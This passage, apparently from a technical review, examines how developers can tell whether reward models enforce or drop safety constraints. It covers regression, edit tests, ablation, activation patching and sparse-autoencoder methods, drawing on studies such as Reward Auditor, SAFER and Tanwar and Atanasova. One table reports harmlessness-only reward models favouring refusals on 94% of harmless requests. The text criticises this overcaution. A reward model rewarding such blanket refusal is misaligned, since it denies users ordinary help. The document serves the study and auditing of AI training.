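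Constraints that agree on most pairs cause a milder version of the problem. Statisticians measure it with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1−R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one constraint's votes that the other constraints predict.

| Pairs on which the two constraints agree | Variance inflation factor | Effect on the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 1 | None |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 times as large |
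| 990 of 1,000 | 25 | 5 times as large |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | Infinite | No separate estimate possible |

Revel and colleagues followed a common rule and removed features with a factor above 5. For two constraints that always favour one response over the other, the factor passes 5 once they agree on about 95% of pairs. Removing one constraint keeps the estimate for the other stable, but that estimate then includes the influence of both. If developers removed privacy for this reason and kept helpfulness, a report on the model would show a strong weight for helpfulness and no sign of a problem with privacy. Developers should list privacy as untested.

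### Which principle wins a conflict

Buyl and colleagues measure priorities without a regression on all the votes. They sort response pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference, and a single principle is enough for a consensus if no other principle opposes it. From each principle's supremacy, the share of conflicts it wins against another principle, they calculate a priority weight $w_c$ for every principle c, chosen so that

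$$\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$$

comes as close as possible to the supremacy of c over c′, with frequent conflicts counting more. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with principles in place of responses. If privacy has a weight 1 higher than helpfulness, it should win 73% of their conflicts.

In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest in the human labels. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest. Helpfulness was bound to rank low because the annotators were looking for harm. None of the 21 principles won or lost all its conflicts, so none worked as an absolute constraint.

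A principle can have high supremacy without having any influence. Suppose the annotators care only about harmlessness. If harmlessness favours the same response as privacy in 90% of the conflicts between privacy and helpfulness, privacy will appear to beat helpfulness 90% of the time. A regression on all three votes would give privacy a weight of about zero, provided that privacy and harmlessness favour different responses in some pairs. Developers who find that a principle has high priority should therefore check which other principles favoured the same responses.

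### Editing one feature at a time

A regression can also attribute the effect of an unlisted feature to a constraint. For example, responses that protect privacy may be shorter, and the reward model may score short answers higher. To rule this out, developers can remove the home address from the response that contains it and leave the rest unchanged. They should also make a control edit, such as removing an equally long sentence about when to post the letter. If both edits raise the score by 0.3, the model is probably reacting to length. If removing the address raises it by 1.5 while the control edit still raises it by 0.3, the address itself affects the score.

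When developers edit the prompt, they need to compare the reward gap between responses before and after the edit, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Suppose a parent asks about fever medicine without giving the child's weight, and the exact dose (C) scores 0.4 higher than the general guidance (B). The developers add the weight and the dosing table to the question, and C still scores 0.4 higher. The missing weight didn't affect the gap, so the reward model isn't applying the dose rule to this question. If C had scored 1 lower than B before the edit and 0.4 higher afterwards, the model would have responded to the condition in the rule.

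The editing experiment in *SEAL* was less precise. The researchers had Mistral 7B rewrite 1% of the pairs in HH-RLHF with different vocabulary and grammar but the same meaning. The rewriting often changed several features at once, so they still needed a regression to separate the effects. After the rewriting, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked like the human annotator fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features tested, only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would newly contradict the human label rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive.

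Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a way to test whether the effect of such edits could be due to chance. They use the model's confidence in the preferred response, σ of the reward gap. For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it, which gives a difference $\Delta_i$. The effect size and the test statistic for N pairs are

$$\hat e=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta_i},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\sqrt N$$

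If the edit has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. If c of B random versions are at least that large, the p-value is (c+1)/(B+1). If confidence fell in all five pairs, for example, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns would give a result that large, so the p-value would be about 3%. The researchers consider a reward model unsuitable if the drop is both significant and larger than a margin set by the user.

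They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edits that shouldn't affect a preference, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link to the prompt, and translating the responses or replacing words in them with synonyms. On ordinary chat questions, 22 models became significantly less confident after at least one kind of edit to the responses, and 15 after at least one kind of edit to the prompt. The text reports that 21 models failed on both prompt and response edits, but the detailed results show 15. Models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

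A model that consistently ignores privacy, with or without typos, could pass all these tests. To test a constraint, developers need an edit that *should* matter. They can take pairs in which the preferred response satisfies the constraint and edit that response to violate it. A significant drop in the model's confidence is evidence that the constraint still affects the score.

Failing to find a significant drop is weaker evidence. With an effect size of 0.15, the test statistic is 1.5 for 100 pairs, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and 3 for 400 pairs, which is. The same constraint would seem to be missing in the small test and present in the large one. Before concluding that a constraint has no effect, developers should decide what effect would be too small to matter and collect enough pairs to rule out anything larger. With 400 pairs and an observed effect size of 0.02, the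 true value is probably between about −0.08 and 0.12.

Testing many constraints also raises the chance of a false finding. With 20 constraints that have no effect, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. This is dangerous because people would then rely on a constraint that has no effect. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the expected share of findings that are false.

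Confidence can also hide large changes in the scores. If breaking a rule shrinks the reward gap from 6 to 4, confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. A shift from 1 to −1 is equally large, but confidence falls from 73% to 27%. Policies train on scores, so developers should also run the same test on the reward gaps.

Some evidence suggests that the results matter for training. Zang and colleagues selected ten reward models, five with low risk and five with high risk in their test, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on edited data. The higher the risk, the less often GPT-5 preferred the policy trained on edited data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation probably overstates how well the test would predict results for typical models, because it comes from only ten reward models, chosen from opposite ends of the range. The test also concerns typos and style,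 and nobody has shown that a test of constraints would predict a policy's behaviour as well.

### Did the labels or the training drop it?

A reward model that favours helpfulness over privacy in 90 of 100 conflicting pairs may have accurately learned its annotators' preferences. If the human labels favour helpfulness in 88 of those pairs, the privacy constraint was already missing from the labels. If they favour privacy in 70, the constraint was lost in training.

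A reward model's choices can exaggerate how strongly the labels favour one objective over another. Suppose 40% of annotators favour privacy in every conflict between privacy and helpfulness. A well-trained reward model would always score the more helpful response 0.41 higher, so it would never choose the more private one. Its choices would suggest that it had dropped privacy, although training worked as intended. Comparing the reward gaps with those implied by the vote shares avoids this problem, but it requires several labels per pair.

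Revel and colleagues found that the reward model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 26% of all pairs against the human label, compared with 43% for the model that hadn't trained on it. In 8% of all pairs, the model that hadn't trained on HH-RLHF agreed with the human and the one that had didn't. These figures aren't a count of dropped constraints, because many of the human labels were doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where its labels favoured one response, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked like the human, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way.

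The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo also can't show whether the reward model sacrificed harmlessness. When one response was more helpful and the other more harmless, the researchers counted the more helpful one as GPT-4 Turbo's preference. They therefore recorded GPT-4 Turbo as disagreeing with the human label whenever an annotator had correctly chosen a safe refusal over a helpful but harmful answer. Developers would need to analyse these conflict pairs separately.

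Buyl and colleagues compare people and reward models in two ways. The first is arbitrariness, the share of pairs with a consensus in which the overall preference goes against it. Human labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. For the two reward models that the researchers trained on each dataset, the figures were 22–23% and 13–14%. The models' lower rates on HH-RLHF could mean that some of the annotators' random mistakes averaged out in training.

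Some of the human "arbitrariness" may be disagreement with GPT-4o about the principles, since GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own overall preference, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time on both datasets. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%.

They also calculate the share of principle pairs that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones. The table compares the rankings of reward models and policies with those of the human annotators:

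| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model, Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B policy before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B policy after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B policy before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B policy after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the policies trained with them had very different priorities. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a policy. However, the gap existed before RLHF, and the changes afterwards are smaller than the standard errors. In this experiment, RLHF didn't visibly close the gap, but there is no good reason to think it caused the gap.

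The researchers also didn't look at what the policies write. They showed each policy two responses and asked which was better, because the probabilities a policy assigns to responses it would never write can be unreliable. A policy may be bad at this task and still write acceptable answers. The Llama-3 policy disagreed with the consensus on about two thirds of the HH-RLHF pairs even before RLHF, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it had trouble with the question. To find out whether a policy has dropped a constraint, developers should give it prompts where the constraint conflicts with helpfulness and count the violations in its answers.

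### Training on one objective or both

When a reward model trained on several objectives fails to enforce a constraint, developers can train a second model on that constraint's data alone. If the second model enforces the constraint, the data were sufficient to teach it, and the other objectives probably interfered.

Tanwar and Atanasova made this comparison with 54 reward models. They started from six language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds. The table shows the average accuracy on four safety tests:

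| Test | Right choice | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both | Trained on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.2% |
| Offensive requests | Refuse | 99.0% | 87.0% | 18.7% |
| Do Not Answer, a set of harmful questions | Refuse | 88.7% | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | Answer | 5.8% | 63.9% | 91.4% |

Joint training had very different effects on dangerous and offensive requests. Averaging the two would hide that, for most of the dangerous requests, the jointly trained models preferred a harmful answer. They clearly hadn't lost the preference for refusals altogether, so the constraint seems to apply only in some contexts.

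The 95.8% isn't a good target, though, because models trained only on harmlessness preferred a refusal for nearly every request, including 94% of the harmless ones. They could do well on dangerous requests without recognising any danger. Joint training corrected much of this excessive caution.

The two kinds of request may differ because offensive ones contain easily recognised words, while dangerous ones can look like ordinary requests for instructions. HH-RLHF has more than twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness comparisons, so a model that can't distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones would usually favour the answer. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test this explanation. Developers could do so by making the danger more explicit in the prompt, or by training on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison.

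Researchers could also test whether helpfulness merely outweighs the reward model's preference for refusing dangerous requests. They would pair each refusal with an answer that complies but is too vague to be useful. A model that picks the refusal here and the detailed answer in the original test still has the constraint, but gives it too little weight.

To summarise the effect of joint training, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and jointly trained models get right:

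$$\text{retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It ranged from 0.96 on a test of ordinary instructions to 0.24 on one where the worse response looks more helpful than it is.

On safety tests, retention provides little information beyond accuracy. The harmlessness model almost always prefers the refusal and the helpfulness model almost always prefers the answer, so one of them is right on nearly every item. This makes retention close to the jointly trained model's accuracy. On dangerous requests, for example, retention is 0.43 and accuracy is 0.42. Low retention can also mean that the jointly trained model lost a flawed heuristic that happened to give the right answer.

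The models trained on harmlessness also did better than those trained on helpfulness on several tests that have little to do with harm. In one, where the wrong response is a good answer to a slightly different question, they scored 64.7%, compared with 22.8% for the models trained on helpfulness. The researchers think harmlessness training makes models harder to mislead. But the same models picked the better answer in only 17.8% of the easiest ordinary comparisons, so they may give higher scores to whichever response looks less helpful. Editing the responses one feature at a time could show which explanation is right.

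These results come from very small models, and size made a large difference in one of the two families:

| SmolLM2 model | Dangerous requests, trained on harmlessness | Dangerous requests, trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 360 million parameters | 91.0% | 35.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 99.7% | 69.0% |

The loss shrinks from 69 points to 31 as the model grows, so it may be much smaller in reward models with tens of billions of parameters. However, there is no sign of steady improvement with size in the GPT-2 models. After joint training, the largest scored 44.3% on dangerous requests and the medium-sized one 47.3%, but the test has only 100 such requests, so that difference could easily be chance.

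The HH-RLHF data are also old, and the responses come from much weaker assistants than today's. None of the pairs is labelled for both qualities, so the jointly trained models were not trained on any explicit decision about which should take priority. Newer datasets with separate labels might produce fewer losses. HH-RLHF is still used, though, and Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

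Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a current reward model loses 54 points on dangerous requests, but they can repeat the comparison with their own data. Training extra models is expensive, and a difference between them shows that the objectives interfere but not how, so the researchers also looked for the neurons involved.

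## Evidence from inside the reward model

Careful tests of a reward model's scores can often show whether the model never learned to protect a home address, or did learn to but gives privacy too little weight. Internal analysis could also distinguish a model that can't recognise a home address from one that recognises it but doesn't lower the score.

A language model processes text in layers of units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation. Suppose that one unit in the last layer tracks how helpful a response is and another tracks whether it reveals an address. For the response that gives the address, the activations are 2 and 1. For the response that suggests writing to the employer, they are 1 and 0. The score is the helpfulness activation plus a weight times the address activation. The table shows the reward gap in favour of giving the address, first normally and then with one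 unit switched off:

| Inside the model | Normal gap | Address unit off | Helpfulness unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unit recognises the address | 1.0 | – | 0 |
| A unit recognises it, but its weight is 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A unit recognises it, and its weight is −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

All three models choose the response with the address. A model that can't recognise addresses and one that recognises them but gives them no weight also produce identical scores, so only internal analysis can distinguish them. Neither would steer a policy away from revealing addresses, but the one that recognises them may need fewer labels to learn the constraint. Language models learn to recognise many things from ordinary text, so finding a unit that responds to home addresses isn't evidence that the reward model penalises revealing them.

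### Switching units off and copying activity

Ablation means switching off units, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measuring what changes. When the address unit has a weight of −0.4, switching it off widens the gap from 0.6 to 1.0, so the unit was lowering the score. But the choice stays the same, so a study that counts only right and wrong choices would miss the constraint. Switching off the helpfulness unit reveals more, because the outweighed constraint then decides the choice.

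Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. The activations can come from the same model reading a different response. For example, copying the address unit's activation from the employer response into the run on the other response raises the score from 1.6 to 2.0, which again shows that the unit lowers the score. The activations can also come from a different model, such as one trained only on privacy. If the patched model then protects the address, the copied activations are enough to produce that preference. But this doesn't show that the patched model had such a preference of its own, because the preference came from the other model.

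*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified range of inputs. The range matters because a unit that does not help protect home addresses may still help protect medical records.

### Removing the most active neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova applied both methods to their reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They looked at the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer and gave neuron j in layer l the importance score

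$$s_j^l(\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[a_j^l(x)\big]$$

where a is the neuron's activation and D is the data for the model's own objective. The 10% of neurons with the highest averages counted as the neurons for that objective. The researchers then set them to zero and tested the models again. The table shows accuracy before and after on four of the safety tests:

| Test | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model |
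|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 96% → 72% | 0% → 14% |
| Offensive requests | 99% → 72% | 19% → 35% |
| Do Not Answer | 89% → 67% | 11% → 27% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 6% → 33% | 91% → 70% |

Removing a model's own neurons usually hurt its objective and often helped the other one. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

General damage to the model would produce the same pattern. A damaged model makes more random choices, which lowers high scores and raises low ones. Guessing scores 50% on these tests, and all eight figures moved towards 50%, as did every helpfulness test score that changed by more than ten points. Reward scores also bunched together around zero after the ablation, which fits this explanation.

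On dangerous requests, the helpfulness model preferred a refusal 14% of the time after its helpfulness neurons were removed, up from almost never, even though it had no harmlessness training. A developer who saw a similar rise in a jointly trained model might therefore be wrong to take it as evidence of a harmlessness constraint that helpfulness had outweighed.

Removing random neurons did less harm, but most neurons are less active than the selected ones, so setting them to zero changes less. A fairer control would remove equally active neurons selected using unrelated text.

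Tanwar and Atanasova also tried replacing each activation with its average, which removes the neuron's information about a particular response but keeps its usual level of activity. Five of the six harmlessness models then scored 68–79% on their own kind of test data, close to their normal 70–74%. Setting the same neurons to zero had reduced them to 52–68%, so much of the damage from zeroing these models may come from zero being an unnatural value. This explanation fits the helpfulness models less well, since four of the six fell below 50% even with averages. Tanwar and Atanasova preferred zeros because the results with averages varied widely between runs.

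The importance score can also give a high rank to neurons that don't help distinguish between responses. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 for both responses in a pair, while another has 0.2 for the first response and 0 for the second. In a model that adds up weighted activations, only the second neuron affects the reward gap, but the importance score ranks the first far higher. Tanwar and Atanasova found that chosen and rejected responses produced very similar activations, so a high average is little evidence that a neuron helps to tell them apart. They also tested selecting neurons by how much their activity had changed during reward training. That rule comes closer to measuring what the model learned from the labels, but they rejected it because removing the neurons it selected had less effect.

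### Do the objectives compete for the same neurons?

The neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both groups divided by the number in either. Two random groups, each with a tenth of the network's neurons, would overlap by only about 5%. Tanwar and Atanasova also made a stricter comparison, using random groups with the same share of neurons from each layer as the real groups, and these overlapped by 30%. This overlap is higher than 5% because the selected neurons are concentrated in the later layers.

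The comparison doesn't account for the fact that each pair of models started from the same pretrained language model. Neurons that were very active in that model probably stayed active after either kind of training, so an overlap of 50% could mean that the objectives share neurons, or only that some neurons are active whatever the text. The researchers trained every model with three random seeds, so they could measure the overlap between two harmlessness models. If that figure were also about 50%, the overlap between objectives would mean very little.

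To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova removed different groups from the jointly trained models:

| Neurons removed | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter more in these models than the others. But if each objective has 10% of the neurons and the overlap is 50%, the shared group contains 6.7% of all neurons and the other two groups 3.3% each. The researchers would then have removed twice as many neurons when they removed the shared group as when they removed either of the others. The paper also reports that the shared neurons are under 5% of the total, which would make the groups more equal but the overlap no more than a third. The shared neurons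 may also be the most active, since they ranked in the top tenth for both objectives. A control group of the same size and activity would show how much of the damage comes from removing neurons that the objectives share.

The averages also combine gains and losses. Accuracy fell from 88% to 65% on offensive requests and rose from 21% to 36% on a set of trick questions. As in the single-objective models, the large changes moved accuracy towards 50%.

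The patching experiment is better evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into the jointly trained model, once from the helpfulness model and once from the harmlessness model. A test scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On the harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen ones. If no test scored 0, an average of −0.50 would mean that three tests scored −1 for every one that scored +1. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry information specific to each objective.

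On the helpfulness tests, however, the averages were −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, which shows almost no conflict. The average for the shared neurons was exactly zero on dangerous requests, where joint training had done great harm. The measure also does not account for the size of each change, so a half-point shift counts as much as a thirty-point shift.

Even a clear opposite effect wouldn't prove that the objectives compete for neurons. The two donor models usually give opposite verdicts on safety tests, so copying the neurons that encode those verdicts should shift the recipient's verdicts in opposite directions, even if the recipient has enough neurons for both objectives. Researchers could test for competition by adding neurons to the joint model, or reserving separate ones for each objective, and checking whether the losses shrink without changing the data.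 If they don't, the mix of labels is a more likely cause, since HH-RLHF contains far more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness comparisons.

All this evidence comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the results differed between models. Removing the harmlessness neurons lowered the largest SmolLM2 model's score on the harmlessness tests by 24 points but didn't change GPT-2 Large's. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to a peculiarity of GPT-2 Large. They may be right, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether a new reward model has the same peculiarity.

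### Scores made from named features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has units. One neuron may then respond to home addresses, recipes and French verbs. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list:

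$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the vector b to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Limiting each text to a few entries is meant to make each entry represent one recognisable feature.

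Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using activations at the ends of sentences in general text.
2. They discarded the layers above it and attached the autoencoder's encoder, which they then kept fixed.
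3. They trained the remaining layers and one weight per feature on ordinary preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of it.

The score of a response is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

For the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3, the list has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. GPT-4o described one as harmful actions and advice, with a weight of −0.000877, and another as calculations and programming, with a weight of 0.000801. If a response works out a dangerous dose and activates the harmful-advice feature at 1,000 and the calculation feature at 1,500, they contribute −0.88 and +1.20, raising the score by 0.32 overall. A developer could see from this that the constraint against harmful advice is present but outweighed. If the harmful-advice feature had been active with a weight of zero,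 the model would have detected the danger without lowering the score for it.

The design didn't make the reward model less accurate overall. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with more parameters. But it scored lower than the Skywork model on the benchmark's safety questions, 91.3 compared with 94.2.

The sum is exact, but the descriptions of its features can be imprecise. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations. Its examples include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. A developer looking for a privacy constraint might take this feature as proof of one, although the model may partly be rewarding politeness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability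 in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that a description can predict a feature's activity and still fit unrelated features. It recommends testing descriptions on new examples and checking that they distinguish the feature from its neighbours. For privacy, researchers could compare responses with and without an address, keeping the closing line the same.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the feature most strongly associated with the chosen responses to safety prompts, multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores for the chosen responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 rose, while other scores barely changed. They conclude that the features are causally controllable.

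That is true, but it follows largely from the formula, because changing a weight by Δw always changes the score by Δw times the feature's activation. The experiment also shows that this feature is active mainly on the responses the researchers wanted to affect. Even this is less certain than it looks, because "everything else" combined the unsafe responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, which could make a rise in the unsafe responses' scores hard to see. Rewriting the weight also shows what the model can do after a change, whereas an auditor wants to know what the original model does.

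A missing feature also doesn't prove that the model lacks a constraint. The autoencoder may have split privacy over several features or failed to capture it. The layers below the autoencoder also changed during reward training, so they could protect privacy by making other features less active whenever an address appears. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which uses reward models with an explicit rubric, warns that behaviour missing from the rubric stays outside direct control. A developer who relies on a list of feature names likewise lacks direct control over anything the list leaves out.

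### Tracing safety features back to the labels

Sparse autoencoders can also help to find the training pairs that teach a constraint. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset. They ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder by how differently each responded to chosen and rejected responses:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

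Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity on the chosen and the rejected responses, and C stops rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating. Human ratings matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of a random sample of 500 features. This supports the ratings, but it is easier to agree on whether a feature concerns safety than on exactly what it detects.

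They then used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed those labels and trained new reward models. The table shows the results for the one-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, where the original model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat:

| How they chose 5% of labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the size of the reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
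| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, selected using the features, lowered the safety score to 83.1. A developer checking for damaged safety data would therefore benefit from inspecting the pairs these features pick out. Removing the 4% of pairs that scored worst on the features raised the safety score slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2.

This experiment shows that the selected labels matter for safety, but not that the reward model computes its scores from the 32 features, because Shi and colleagues changed the training data and left the features alone. To test that, they would have to switch the features off in the original model and check whether it still scores safe responses higher than unsafe ones. Pairs chosen with PKU-SafeRLHF's own safe/unsafe labels might also have worked just as well, and comparing the two selection methods would show what the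 autoencoder adds.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between information a network contains and a preference that affects its output. The method left a language model unchanged and used an autoencoder to find 128 directions in its activity that were more common in preferred responses and 128 that were more common in rejected ones. A small network then learned to turn measurements of these 256 directions into a score. With about 1,000 labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it predicted preferences more accurately than most of the fine-tuned reward models it was compared with.

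The language model therefore already contained much of the information needed to judge safety, though some of that information may come from its earlier training as an assistant. A reward model built on it could contain the same information without using it to compute the score, so an auditor who can read "unsafe" from the activations still has to show that the score depends on that information.

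### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test a diagnostic method by deliberately omitting or reversing one constraint in the training labels, then checking whether the method identifies the altered constraint. A literature search found no published test of this kind for conflicting safety constraints in reward models. One may exist, and research on auditing language models for hidden objectives is a likely place to look.

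Two of the studies above partly address this. Tanwar and Atanasova deliberately left harmlessness out of their helpfulness reward models, and Shi and colleagues deliberately reversed safety labels. But both groups knew what they had changed, so they did not have to work it out from the finished model.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tested an interpretability method against a known reward, though they studied policies rather than reward models. They trained three small language models to write positive film reviews, using a reward based on a published list of sentiment scores for words. They then trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the reward from autoencoder features, and compared its estimates with the list. The rank correlations were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02, and only the second was statistically significant.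 For "precious", the probe gave −0.81, while the list has +2.7.

The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting 76–92% right. But some of that success came from how the researchers chose the training examples, because they used the known sentiment to decide which ones were positive. The low correlations could mean that the policy had not learned the value of "precious", or that it had and the probe failed to read it. Marks and colleagues suspect that the policies had not learned the values, because the errors were larger for words that the policies seldom used. To know which part failed, researchers need models whose behaviour they have checked separately.

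For privacy and helpfulness, they could train reward models from the same language model on four versions of the same pairs:

| Right answer | Labels when privacy and helpfulness conflict | Labels when only privacy differs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Favour privacy | Favour privacy |
| Outweighed | Favour helpfulness | Favour privacy |
| Absent | Favour helpfulness | Random |
| Reversed | Favour helpfulness | Favour the less private response |

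The test would then run as follows:

1. Train several models on each version, with different random seeds.
2. Check each model on new pairs. A model meant to lack the constraint might still have picked it up from general harmlessness labels, which would make the planned answer wrong.
3. Give the models to analysts under code names, without the training data. Include other constraints, such as the dose rule, so that the analysts don't know where to look.
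4. Have them record an answer for every constraint before they see the key.
5. Give a second group of analysts the same time and computing budget but access only to the scores.

With 20 models spread evenly over the four answers, an analyst guessing at random would get about five right on privacy, and would get nine or more right only about 4% of the time. The analysts could also try automatic methods. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), some recent methods have language models propose possible biases in a reward model and then check them.

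Models without the constraint would probably be the hardest to diagnose with internal methods, because they would still recognise a home address. An analyst who relied on finding a feature for addresses would report a constraint in all 20 models. The second group could fit a regression to reward gaps on conflict pairs and on pairs that differ only in privacy, which should identify most of the four answers. If the second group does as well as the first, developers have no reason to pay for internal analysis for this diagnosis.
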